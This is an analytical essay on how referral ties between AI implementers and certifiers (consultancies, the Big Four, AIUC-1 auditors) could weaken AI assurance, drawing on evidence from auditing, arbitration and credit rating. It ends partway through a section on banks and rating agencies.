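# Referral ties between AI implementers and certifiers, and what they do to the credibility of AI assurance

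## Who certifies AI, and how are certifiers tied to the firms that prepare it?

AI assurance is the work of examining an AI system, or the company that builds or runs it, and vouching for the result to people who cannot examine it themselves. These people are the relying parties, such as a hospital choosing software, an insurer pricing a policy, a regulator, or a job applicant whose CV a program has sorted. They act on the assessment but usually have not paid for it. The certifier is the firm that vouches, whether it issues a certificate, an audit opinion or a set of test results. "Assessor" is a broader term that also covers individual auditors and evaluators. The audited company is the one under examination. Before the certifier arrives, it has often paid an implementer (a consultancy, a systems integrator or a seller of compliance software) to build the system or get it ready.

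Implementers and certifiers work for the same clients a few months apart, so they get to know each other. When one regularly sends clients to the other, with or without payment, the two have a referral tie. A certifier that fails too many of an implementer's clients may stop receiving them. It is hard to establish how often this risk influences certification decisions. Accredited certification of AI management is barely two years old, so most of the evidence comes from older trades such as credit rating.

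### From the consultant to the certificate

Hartwell is an invented company with 80 employees and one product, an AI agent (a program that acts on its own within limits) that reads insurance claims and proposes payouts. A large insurer wants to buy the agent, but its purchasing department wants proof that Hartwell manages its AI responsibly. Nobody at Hartwell has prepared such proof before, so the company pays a consultancy to compare Hartwell's practices with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, write the missing policies and train the staff. Hartwell may also subscribe to a software firm's service for storing the evidence.

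Hartwell then asks the consultant who should do the audit, and the consultant names a certifier. The consultant may make the introduction for free or receive a commission from the certifier. Or the consultant may have already sold Hartwell the audit as part of a package, and pass part of the price on to the certifier. Hartwell may not know which arrangement applies, and the insurer almost certainly doesn't.

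Next Hartwell signs a contract with the certifier and pays it. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025), a brochure from the Swiss firm of the large accounting network KPMG, describes the usual process. Auditors first read the documents. In a second stage they interview staff and check that the controls work in practice. Hartwell corrects any problems they find and sends evidence of the corrections, and the certifier then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year and a new certification audit in the third. Hartwell is therefore a source of recurring income that the certifier can lose. The certifier uses some of that income to pay fees to an accreditation body, the organisation that checks certifiers. KPMG gives no prices, but it lists gap assessments, coaching, auditors' fees and IT upgrades as the likely costs and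 says the total depends on factors such as the company's size and how many uses of AI it has.

Finally, Hartwell emails the certificate to the insurer, which pays nothing for it. The certificate shows the certifier's name and an accreditation mark, but not who made the introduction or on what terms.

### What each kind of assessment establishes

Hartwell bought a certificate for a management system under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that dates from December 2023. ICAEW, the professional body of chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that such a system exists to set policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly. The certificate is good evidence that Hartwell has put someone in charge, written down its risks and reviews them, but poor evidence that the agent proposes the right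 payouts. A company can have a well-run management system and a bad model, at least until one of its own reviews catches the problem. Sensiba, an American accounting firm that certifies companies to ISO 42001, concedes that the standard "does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards actually work".

A SOC 2 report is an attestation, in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. Security is always in scope, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months. The insurer could use a SOC 2 report on Hartwell to learn, for example, who can open the claims files. But the opinion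 could be clean even if Hartwell's agent underpaid every claimant over seventy.

A bias audit compares how often a tool's outcomes favour members of different groups. The best-known law requiring one is New York City's Local Law 144, which applies to employers who use certain automated hiring tools. If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. This ratio measures the disparity in one set of data, between the groups the auditor counted. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the ratio does not show whether the tool picks good workers.

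In a model evaluation, testers run the model on a set of tasks and record, for example, whether it obeys an instruction hidden in a document, leaks private data, or can break into a computer. Of the four kinds of assessment, this one comes closest to the behaviour that relying parties care about. It also goes out of date fastest, because the results hold only for the version tested and under the conditions of the test. The model may still have harmful behaviours that the tests did not trigger.

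Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use an existing distinction between process audits and technology-oriented audits. Audits against ISO 42001 and SOC 2 are process audits, while bias audits and model evaluations are technology-oriented. Kim and colleagues want assessors to do both throughout a system's life, working continuously and constructively with the people involved to reduce risks. This approach has considerable merit, but it also brings assessors close to the implementer's job, because implementers sell help with reducing risks.

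### Accreditation, and who pays

Anyone can issue a certificate, so oversight bodies accredit certifiers, formally recognising them as competent and impartial. In Britain this is done by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which PECB, a training company, describes as assessing the technical competence and impartiality of organisations that certify, inspect and test. Its American counterpart is ANAB. According to Sensiba, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO 42001 in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba the following May. The first recipient was Schellman, an American audit firm. ANAB accredited both firms before the final text of ISO/IEC 42006, the dedicated standard for such certifiers, came out in July 2025.

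Certification and accreditation are easily confused. When PwC Canada (2026) announced that it would certify companies to ISO 42001, it called the new business "accreditation services", but accreditation is the job of the bodies that assess certifiers.

Accreditation doesn't change who pays the certifier. Hartwell chose and paid its own, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. One reason for the arrangement is that the audited company holds the code, the data and the staff, which outside assessors can struggle to reach without its cooperation. But it also lets the company shop for a lenient assessor. American legislators are now considering the same arrangement for the developers of the most powerful models. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals under which the government licenses private "independent verification organizations" that compete to certify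 developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to retain one. California's SB 813, which failed, would have offered protection from lawsuits to developers who met a private body's standards. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which a state department may approve up to five such organisations. The essay objects that under all three, developers would typically select and pay the organisation that judges them.

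Independence has two senses. An assessor is independent in fact if no outside interest sways its judgment, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew its interests would see no cause for doubt. ISO standards use "impartiality" for much the same thing. An assessor can be independent in fact but not in appearance. For example, an auditor who gets half her work from one consultancy may still fail that consultancy's clients without hesitation. An insurer reading the certificate cannot know her character, so it can judge only by appearance, and only if somebody has told it about the consultancy.

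Kim and colleagues favour third-party assessment because it reduces conflicts of interest. They define it as assessment by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a certifier that depends on one implementer's referrals for its income still counts as third-party.

### AIUC-1: a standard, an audit and an insurance policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a certification for AI agents. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by security executive Lenny Zeltser, the framework has more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and reliability, and requires annual audits and quarterly technical retests. Independent audit firms collect the evidence and write the reports, while AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical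 tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that becomes available with certification.

Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes the process from the auditor's side. The firm helps the client define which agent will be assessed, identifies gaps, reviews the evidence and makes sure the client closes the gaps before technical testing starts. During the tests, the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts, and the client fixes the weaknesses they reveal. Sensiba then writes the audit report and sends it to AIUC, which issues the certificate. This would test Hartwell more thoroughly than ISO 42001, because someone would attack the claims agent. But Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit.

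Zeltser's larger concern is the chain of incentives. The vendor picks its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. A company above them earns money at several points if more agents pass. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the design with the credit rating agencies that took fees from the issuers they rated.

AIUC sells insurance as well as certification, so if it certifies a dangerous agent, it will have to pay for the damage. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reported that the price and availability of its cover depend on the audit results, so safer systems get better terms. Rune Kvist, a co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that this works like the discount a driver gets for airbags and anti-lock brakes.

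The strength of that answer depends on what share of certified agents AIUC also insures, and what share of each loss it bears itself instead of passing to other insurers. As a hypothetical example, if it insured one in ten certified agents and kept a fifth of every loss, it would bear about two cents of each dollar lost through the agents it had certified. High shares would give AIUC a real financial incentive to certify carefully, but with low shares it would be left with the incentive every certifier has, which is to protect its reputation.

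In October 2026, the AICPA partnered with AIUC on a joint offering, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the offering as a combination of the two assessments. The AICPA, which writes the criteria for SOC 2, now promotes a private company's certificate alongside its own.

### The ties, from weakest to strongest

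The weakest tie is the unpaid recommendation. A client asks the consultant for a certifier, and she names one she thinks well of. Neither firm owes the other anything, and the conversation leaves no record. In a mutual referral, the certifier also refers companies that are not ready for an audit to the consultant. Neither firm pays the other, but each could lose referrals by annoying the other. Firms have little reason to publish such understandings, and a documented case in AI certification is hard to find.

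The nearest public example of paid referrals in AI comes from AI CERTs, which certifies professionals, not systems or companies, so no product's safety depends on its certificates. Its *Partner Benefits that Power Your Growth* offers partners a 30% commission on each successful referral and a dashboard to track the results. The page shows that a business selling certificates can treat commissions as ordinary.

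In co-marketing, an implementer and a certifier use each other's names in their promotion. It is common in AI and easy to document because it is public. AIQURIS's *Stronger AI assurance through expert testing partners*, from a firm that helps organisations manage AI risk, presents the testing companies AIDX, Vulcan and Tescom as the firm's partners in "end-to-end" assurance. The Trust Builders' *AIUC-1, independent AI agent certification* comes from a small implementer that calls itself an "early partner" for AIUC-1 and sells readiness work, implementation and support during the audit. AIUC may see the relationship differently. A customer who reads either page will probably take the assessor's name as an endorsement of the preparer.

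An exclusive partner network goes further, because the implementer deals only with certifiers on a closed list and a client who wants a different one must find it alone. AIUC-1 partly resembles this, since a vendor can choose only among auditors that AIUC has accredited. Sensiba names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind besides itself, and BSI offers the audit of operational controls too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. But AIUC owns the standard and does not prepare clients, and it checks competence by observing a new auditor at work in a witness audit before granting full accreditation. A list that an implementer draws up for commercial reasons would have no such check.

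In a bundled sale, the client pays one price for both preparation and assessment. Such packages became a selling point in the market for SOC 2 reports, where they caused problems. The AICPA's offering with AIUC combines two assessments and includes no preparation, so it is not a bundled sale in this sense.

Common ownership means that one owner holds both an implementer and a certifier as separate companies. The tie matters even if the certifier doesn't depend on referrals, because the owner profits when the implementer can promise its clients a smooth audit. A relying party would have to search company registers to discover the link, and there is no well-documented case in AI.

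In the closest arrangement, one firm or network both prepares clients and certifies them. KPMG's Swiss brochure is the clearest example. KPMG offers to assess a client's readiness, "close gaps and build a certifiable AI Management System", carry out a pre-audit and, as an accredited certification body, issue the certificate. The brochure does not show that any single client has bought all of these services. Accreditation rules restrict what a certifier may sell to a company it certifies, but the brochure's small print does not cover companies that buy both preparation and a certificate. It warns only that some services may be off limits to companies whose financial accounts KPMG audits.

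Certifiers differ in the range of services they advertise. Schellman advertises that it works only as an independent assessor, "not as a consultant or advisor". Coalfire (2026), which announced its provisional AIUC-1 accreditation in May, describes itself more broadly as a "cybersecurity services and solutions company".

### The accounting networks on both sides

The Big Four accounting networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) both help companies adopt AI and offer to vouch for it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* reports that they compete with technology companies to build AI tools and agents for clients, and that consulting brings in almost half of global revenue at EY, KPMG and PwC and nearly two-thirds at Deloitte. Kissin (2025), in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*, found that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing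 AI assurance services in June 2025, hoping to repeat the profits they had made from auditing companies' environmental and social claims.

*Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use* (Umesh, 2026) reports that Deloitte's expanded offering of August 2026 explicitly combines advice and assurance. The firm will help a company set up its AI governance and will also assess "what their AI actually does". In the same month, *Tech news* (Gaetano, 2026) reported that EY would sell tailored AI solutions. EY had already marketed help with the evidence and controls that make AI accountable in *Know Your AI* (2023). PwC's Canadian firm began certifying to ISO 42001 in February.

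KPMG firms act as preparers, certifiers and certified companies. The Swiss firm offers both AI certification and preparation for it. The Australian firm holds an ISO 42001 certificate from BSI, the British standards body. In August 2026, KPMG announced that its American firm had become the first of the Big Four with an AI capability certified under AIUC-1. These are legally separate companies under one brand, and each engagement may be entirely proper, but a reasonable outsider might still wonder how strictly one member firm would assess a system that another had installed. The networks would reply that they have managed this conflict in financial auditing for decades, with internal barriers and lists of forbidden services. That is true, but it took a good deal of legislation.

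### Two hard cases

A free list of certifiers is a referral tie if it regularly sends clients to the same few firms. Suppose Hartwell's consultancy recommends no one, but gives every client the names of three accredited certifiers and takes no payment for it. If its 60 clients a year divide evenly among the three, each certifier gets 20. That is 1 per cent of the business of a certifier with 2,000 clients, which would hardly notice losing it, but 40 per cent for a young firm with 50 clients. This share is the referral concentration. At 40 per cent, the certifier has reason to fear being dropped from the list, even if the consultancy never threatens or pays it. The strength of the tie depends on the concentration and on who controls the list. A long enough list would be harmless, and a consultancy that gave out the accreditation body's full register would have no tie at all.

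Suppose a software firm stores Hartwell's evidence and charges the auditor a fee to log in. The money runs from certifier to implementer, as a commission would, though the firm can fairly say that it is selling a tool that saves the auditor days of work. The fee is a software subscription if three conditions hold: an auditor whom Hartwell found on its own pays the same as one whom the firm suggested, paying does not buy a place in the firm's directory of auditors, and Hartwell can export its evidence free of charge and give it to an auditor who refuses to pay. If paying does buy a place in the directory, the fee is a paid referral. If an auditor who does not pay cannot do the work, the firm is running an exclusive network and charging for entry.

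### A market of unknown size

There are few reliable figures on the size of the market. In July 2025, BSI (2025) put the number of British firms offering AI assurance in the "hundreds" and added that AI developers provide many of these services, which raised concerns about independence and rigour. It gave no revenue figures. The number of firms is a weak measure of market size, since a two-person consultancy and a Big Four practice each count once. Investment is another rough indicator. AIUC started with $15 million in 2025, and *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that it had raised $40 million by September 2026. New certifiers are also still entering the market. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported another American accounting firm's accreditation in July.

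As evidence of demand, BSI cites its own February 2025 survey of 8,911 working professionals in eight countries. Among senior leaders, 63% would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them, while only 22% of business leaders said their organisation had an established programme for governing AI. If both figures are roughly right, many companies will need an implementer's help before they can seek certification, which encourages referrals between implementers and certifiers.

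When BSI published these numbers, Mark Thirlwell, its global digital director, warned of the risk of a "wild west" of unchecked providers with radically different levels of assessment. BSI has a commercial interest in that warning, since it competes with those providers and sells copies of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard it announced that day as the remedy. The concern is still plausible, but the standard addresses only part of it. ISO/IEC 42006 covers audits of management systems against ISO 42001, not bias audits or model evaluations. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, cautioned that people sometimes mistake it for a standard for all AI audits.

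## How can a referral soften a verdict?

Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, and accounting scholars have long asked what keeps those auditors honest. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives an influential answer. An existing client is worth keeping because the auditor has already learned its business. A client who knows this can threaten to leave over a harsh report. But if the auditor gives in and someone finds out, it risks the income from all its other clients. An auditor with many clients therefore has more to lose by cheating for one of them, and it also depends less on that client. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms would be more independent.

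A referral tie undoes the protection a certifier gets from having many small clients. A certifier may have hundreds of clients, each worth less than 1% of its income, and still depend on one implementer that referred most of them. A harsh report on any of those clients could lose it all future referrals from that implementer.

### A worked example

The figures are invented. A certifier has 200 clients, each worth $5,000 a year after costs, so its annual margin is $1 million. One implementer referred 120 of them, including Hartwell, the small company with the claims agent. The auditor finds that Hartwell should not pass.

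If the certifier fails Hartwell, there is a 50% chance that Hartwell leaves, which is an expected loss of $2,500. There is also a 5% chance that the implementer moves its other 119 clients elsewhere. Those clients are worth $595,000 a year, so this adds $29,750 and brings the expected cost of the honest report to $32,250.

The certifier loses nothing by passing Hartwell unless someone finds out. If discovery would cost the certifier its whole $1 million margin for the year, honesty pays only when the chance of discovery is above about 3.2% ($32,250 divided by $1 million). If Hartwell had come on its own, with no implementer to offend, a chance above 0.25% would have been enough.

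The margin per client cancels out of this sum. For a certifier with N clients, of whom k came from one implementer, let a be the chance that a harsh report loses the client and b the chance that it loses the implementer. Honesty pays when the chance of discovery exceeds

(a + b(k − 1)) / N.

Without a tie, the threshold is a/N, which shrinks towards zero as the certifier grows. This is the protection in DeAngelo's argument. With a tie, the threshold settles near b multiplied by the referral concentration, k/N, so growth protects a certifier only if the new clients come from sources other than the referring implementer. A certifier ten times as large that still got 60% of its clients from one implementer would face a threshold of about 3.0%, hardly lower than before.

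The result depends heavily on the 5%, which is the hardest figure to observe. At 1% the threshold would be about 0.8%, and at 20% it would be about 12%. The calculation uses the certifier's own guess at b.

The model covers only one decision, but a certifier that passes one unfit client will probably pass others, and each is another chance of discovery. Discovery could cost much more than a year's margin if the accreditation body withdrew its recognition, or much less if the certifier could claim an honest mistake. The model also leaves out the new clients a certifier may find after losing an implementer, and the auditors who would fail Hartwell however much income they lost. Finally, it allows only a pass or a fail, whereas a real auditor can soften a verdict by degrees, for example by recording a serious gap as a minor one.

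### Do dependent auditors go easy?

Financial auditing offers a partial test, because some clients matter a great deal to the local office that audits them. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied 6,747 American companies audited by the Big Five, the leading accounting networks of the time. Measured by the sales of the companies audited, even the largest client made up less than 0.2% of its auditor's national business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's. Among the 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, the clients that mattered most to their offices were more likely to receive a going-concern report, a warning of substantial doubt that the company can survive another year. In the wider sample, the clients that mattered most also had less room to make their earnings look better.

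So the offices were tougher on the clients they depended on most. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to fear of lawsuits and reputational damage, since both risks grow with the size of the client. They point out that a claim for a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual global revenue of any Big Five firm.

Dependence on a client seems to do the most harm where a bad audit carries little risk for the auditor. Chen, Wu and Sun (2011), in *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China*, found that from 1995 to 2000 individual auditors were less likely to give important clients a modified opinion, meaning anything other than a clean one. From 2001 to 2004, when the legal environment had become friendlier to investors, they were more likely to give important clients a modified opinion. Chen, Li and Chi, in *Client importance and audit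 quality*, also found that audit quality among individual partners in China fell as the client's importance rose.

That is a bad sign for referral ties. General Motors brings its auditor both a large income and a large risk. An implementer's 120 small clients together bring a certifier as much income as one very large client, but a bad certificate for Hartwell exposes the certifier only to the failure of a company with 80 employees. The certifier depends on the income without having as much reason to be cautious. This is an inference, since none of these studies looked at referrals, but regulators have had a similar concern. Reynolds and Francis cite an Australian standard that warned audit offices against relying on one client "or group of connected clients" and suggested 15% of revenue as a rough limit for a single client. Companies that shared only a consultant probably would not have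 counted as connected.

### Strict certifiers lose business

Referrals can lower standards even if no certifier changes its behaviour. An implementer sees many audits, so it learns which certifiers give failing verdicts. If it sends those certifiers fewer clients, the lenient ones grow.

Suppose that half of all clients go to strict certifiers, which fail 20% of the companies they see, and half go to lenient ones, which fail 5%. The overall failure rate is 12.5%. Each year, implementers move a tenth of the strict certifiers' clients to the lenient ones. After five years, the strict certifiers have less than 30% of the market and the overall failure rate has dropped to about 9.4%, though every certifier is as strict as it was at the start.

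The best evidence for this route comes from disputes between American investors and their brokers. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examines cases in which both sides received the same randomly generated list of arbitrators and then influenced who would be chosen. The brokerage firm usually knew the names from earlier cases, while the customer did not. In the paper's 2019 version, which covers roughly 9,000 cases, arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were 40% more likely to be selected than those with a record of favouring consumers. Because the lists were random, this difference cannot be due to which arbitrators were available.

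Selection also changes how arbitrators behave. They earn money only from the cases for which they are selected, so they compete by choosing how friendly to be to the industry, as the three economists explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. In their 2018 working paper, Egan and colleagues used a model to estimate that selecting arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award to consumers by $60,000. They attributed 40% of that effect to competition, which had tilted the whole pool towards the industry, so even a well-informed consumer could not avoid that part.

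Like the brokerage firm in arbitration, the implementer has an advantage because it knows the certifiers' habits. The relying party is worse off than the investor, who could at least strike names from the list of arbitrators. Hartwell's insurer, for example, has no say in the choice of certifier. However, leniency is easier to measure in arbitrators than in certifiers, because an arbitrator can please one side only by disappointing the other, and both sides see the decision.

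The evidence from house appraisal is weaker. In *Collateral Valuation and Borrower Financial Constraints*, Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao (2013) found that valuations for American homeowners who were refinancing averaged more than 5% too high, and that the bias was larger when a broker had arranged the loan. The brokers may have picked obliging appraisers, but they may also have pressured ordinary ones or attracted the borrowers who most needed a high figure.

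An implementer may have good reason to drop a certifier, such as slow or incompetent auditors. The Appraisal Institute, a professional body for appraisers, addresses the same difficulty in mortgage lending in *When Vertical Integration Tests Appraiser Independence* (2026). It accepts that an appraiser who reports an unwelcome value must still answer for bad work, but it wants lenders to be able to show that they choose appraisers by documented standards of competence, regardless of the effect on the loan. Nobody asks implementers to show this about the certifiers they recommend, so few could.

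### Bias without intent

The certifier in the worked example softens its verdict knowingly. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that this is less common. In their account of "moral seduction", professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Three of the same researchers, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, tested the idea in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). They gave 139 auditors from a Big Four firm five difficult accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The others read that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into the company. Nine auditors withdrew their answers. Among the rest, those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of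 the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but a related difference in how the two groups valued the disputed items was not.

The gap is modest, but it appeared even though nobody paid the auditors for a favourable answer and they would never meet the client. They also had reason to be wary of bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction.

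A second experiment tested whether people can set aside a bias when they have a reason to. The 112 participants, most of them young adults recruited around two universities, worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by eight professors. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

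Moore and colleagues also varied how agents were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some had clients who could reward them afterwards with "future business" worth up to $10. The last condition most resembles a referral tie. The pay scheme did not significantly change the private valuations, and even agents on a fixed fee favoured their own side. In a third experiment, all agents received a fixed fee and some spent a few minutes getting to know their clients. The bias appeared again, and getting to know the client did not significantly increase it.

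Money may still matter. With 56 agents spread over six conditions, the second experiment could have missed a fairly large effect of pay. The stakes were a few dollars, and no participant risked prosecution for a false report. The agents had also started out as open advocates, which a certifier never does. Still, the experiments make it plausible that taking someone's side can bias a later judgment, even without payment for the result. A certifier that plans audits with an implementer, shares its client calls and appears beside it in webinars could come to see gaps in the evidence as the implementer does. If so, banning commissions would solve only part of the problem.

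### Deadlines and prices

An implementer that sells a package often decides when the audit must finish and how much of the price the certifier gets. This can weaken an assessment even if the auditor is strict and unbiased. Suppose each day of examination has a 20% chance of uncovering a particular flaw in Hartwell's controls. The auditor would have a 74% chance of finding it in six days, but only a 36% chance in two. A promise of certification within a month also leaves little time to fix a problem and test the repair, so an auditor who reports a problem disrupts everyone's schedule.

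There is little direct evidence on deadlines set by a referring firm. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (Moon, Shipman and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier research on whether higher fees buy better financial audits as mixed. A fee can be high for reasons unrelated to the depth of the audit, so a low fee is weak evidence of a shallow one. The number of days auditors spent on the audit would be more informative.

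### When commissions help customers

Economists do not regard commissions as simply corrupting. The standard analysis is by Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, who model an adviser recommending one of two products to a customer who cannot tell which is more suitable. Here the adviser can stand for Hartwell's consultant and the products for audits by two certifiers, A and B. The consultant believes with probability q that A would suit Hartwell better. The certifiers offer her commissions of f_A and f_B. She also cares about giving suitable advice, out of conscience or because bad advice could bring a fine or cost her future business, and w is the value in money that she puts on getting it right. She recommends A whenever

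q ≥ 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w.

If A pays $500, B pays $300 and w is $1,000, the cutoff is 0.4, so the consultant will sometimes recommend A even when she thinks B is nearly 60% likely to be better. If w were only $200, she would recommend A every time.

When both certifiers have the same costs, they offer the same commission. The two payments cancel out, so the advice is as good as it would be without them. When A has lower costs for the same work, it can afford to pay a higher commission and wins more clients. Up to a point this is a benefit, because an adviser who thought only about suitability would ignore the saving. Inderst and Ottaviani credit Mark Pauly with a related argument from 1979 about doctors who pay each other for referrals. Such payments may produce too many referrals, but they also give a general practitioner a reason to choose the more cost-efficient specialist.

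In the model, disclosure can also help or hurt. A customer who can see a large commission trusts the advice less and will pay less for the product, so disclosure pushes commissions down, especially for the cheaper producer, A. If the adviser cares little about suitability, hidden commissions send too many customers to A, and disclosure corrects this. If she cares a lot, A already gets too few customers, and disclosure worsens the shortfall. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Ottaviani concludes that competition through commissions "adds efficiency".

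This argument fits certification poorly because nobody in the model relies on the product without buying it. Inderst and Ottaviani weigh the interests of customers, sellers and, in one version, the adviser, but not those of a third party like the insurer that reads Hartwell's certificate. The certifier that suits Hartwell best may be one that never fails anybody. And certifier A's costs may be low because its auditor stays two days when B's stays six. A would then have the widest margin, offer the highest commission and receive the most referrals. Commissions could steer clients towards efficient certifiers only if something else, such as strict accreditation, stopped certifiers from saving money by examining less.

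### The case for referrals, and the limits of reputation

Referrals do save effort. A consultant who has sat through 50 audits can tell which certifiers understand claims software, something a company with 80 employees can hardly judge on its own. The certifier also spends less on finding clients and may pass on some of the saving.

Certifiers can also argue that their reputation keeps them careful. A certificate is worth buying only if insurers and customers believe it, so a certifier known to favour one implementer's clients would soon lose its buyers. Credit rating agencies made a similar argument when critics blamed them for the subprime crisis. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, modelled this defence formally and found that it holds only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products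 become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings when its reputation is good enough, because it can then lose some reputation and still be believed.

The condition Mathis and colleagues describe applies fairly naturally to referrals, though they were not writing about them. A certifier with many clients from elsewhere has other business to lose in a scandal involving one implementer. The certifier in the worked example gets 40% of its income from elsewhere, but we cannot tell from the model whether that would be enough.

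A certifier may also be strict in public and lenient in private. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, shows how a rating agency can gain from a "double reputation", for credibility among investors and for leniency among the issuers who pay it. This is a danger in markets with few issuers, where the same ones keep coming back and can learn how the agency treats them. Referrals can create the same danger in certification, even though there are thousands of potential clients and each buys rarely. If 120 clients arrive through one implementer, they amount to a single repeat customer, because the implementer can learn from each case how the certifier treats them.

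A reputation for accuracy also requires that mistakes come to light. Investors can eventually compare credit ratings with default rates, but an ISO 42001 certificate contains no prediction that later events could refute as clearly. If Hartwell's agent underpays claimants, the certifier can say that it never vouched for the payouts. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a similar weakness in audits of companies' environmental and social conduct, where ambiguity about what is being audited lets a certificate become "cheap talk". They expect AI audits to run the same risk unless the standards are clear and auditors are selected and paid independently.

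### Better prepared, or more gently judged?

Suppose a certifier passed every client referred by its main implementer but only 75% of those who came on their own. This alone would not prove that referrals had softened its verdicts, because the implementer's job is to find and fix problems before the audit, and clients who have paid for that work ought to pass more often. An implementer may also turn away hopeless cases.

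A back-check, in which a second, independent assessor repeats part of the work, can mislead if it covers only the clients who passed. For example, a certifier might pass all 100 of its referred clients without careful examination, when 95 deserve to pass. It might carefully examine another 100 who came on their own, passing the 70 who deserve it and catching 25 of the 30 who don't. Back-checks would find 5 bad certificates among the 100 referred clients (5%) and 5 among the 75 others who passed (6.7%). The certifier's careless work would look better than its careful work because the referred clients were so well prepared that few deserved to fail.

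The useful comparison is the share of unfit clients that the certifier caught, which is none of 5 in the first group and 25 of 30 in the second. To calculate this share, a back-checker has to examine clients regardless of the certifier's verdict and judge them all by the same standard. Five unfit clients are too few for a firm conclusion, so an accreditation body would need to pool cases over several years or across certifiers.

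Certifiers' records could help show whether referred clients pass because they are better prepared or because the certifier is lenient, if the records included who referred each client. If an implementer's clients pass more often with the certifier it favours than with others, preparation is an unlikely explanation, provided that the implementer doesn't send its weakest clients to the others. A jump in the pass rate soon after a referral agreement begins, with no change in the implementer's methods, would also suggest leniency. Another test is to give auditors the same file with and without the implementer's name. Preparation couldn't explain a higher pass rate with the name, because the evidence is identical. The best test would be to assign certifiers to clients at random, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did.

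## What does the evidence on credit rating agencies show?

Economists have already run comparisons of this kind on credit rating agencies. Several agencies often rate the same borrower, so researchers can see whether one gives higher ratings than the rest. They can then use later defaults to check whether the higher ratings were justified.

A credit rating expresses how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D (default). Each step, such as from A to A−, is called a notch. BBB− is the lowest investment-grade rating, and many investors are not allowed to hold anything rated below it. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business.

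Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings. Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, explains that agencies lost income because people used the ratings without paying. Now the issuer (the company or bank that sells the debt) pays the agency, and investors read the rating for free. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, report that in 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. At the maximum rate, a $1 billion bond would cost $425,000 to rate.

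### Banks as implementers

The closest counterpart to an implementer is the bank that arranges structured debt. The bank pools thousands of mortgages or other loans and sells the right to their payments in slices called tranches. The lower tranches absorb losses first, which lets the top ones earn AAA ratings. The bank decides which loans go into the pool and how large each tranche is. It also chooses the agencies that rate the deal, and a few months later it brings them another one.

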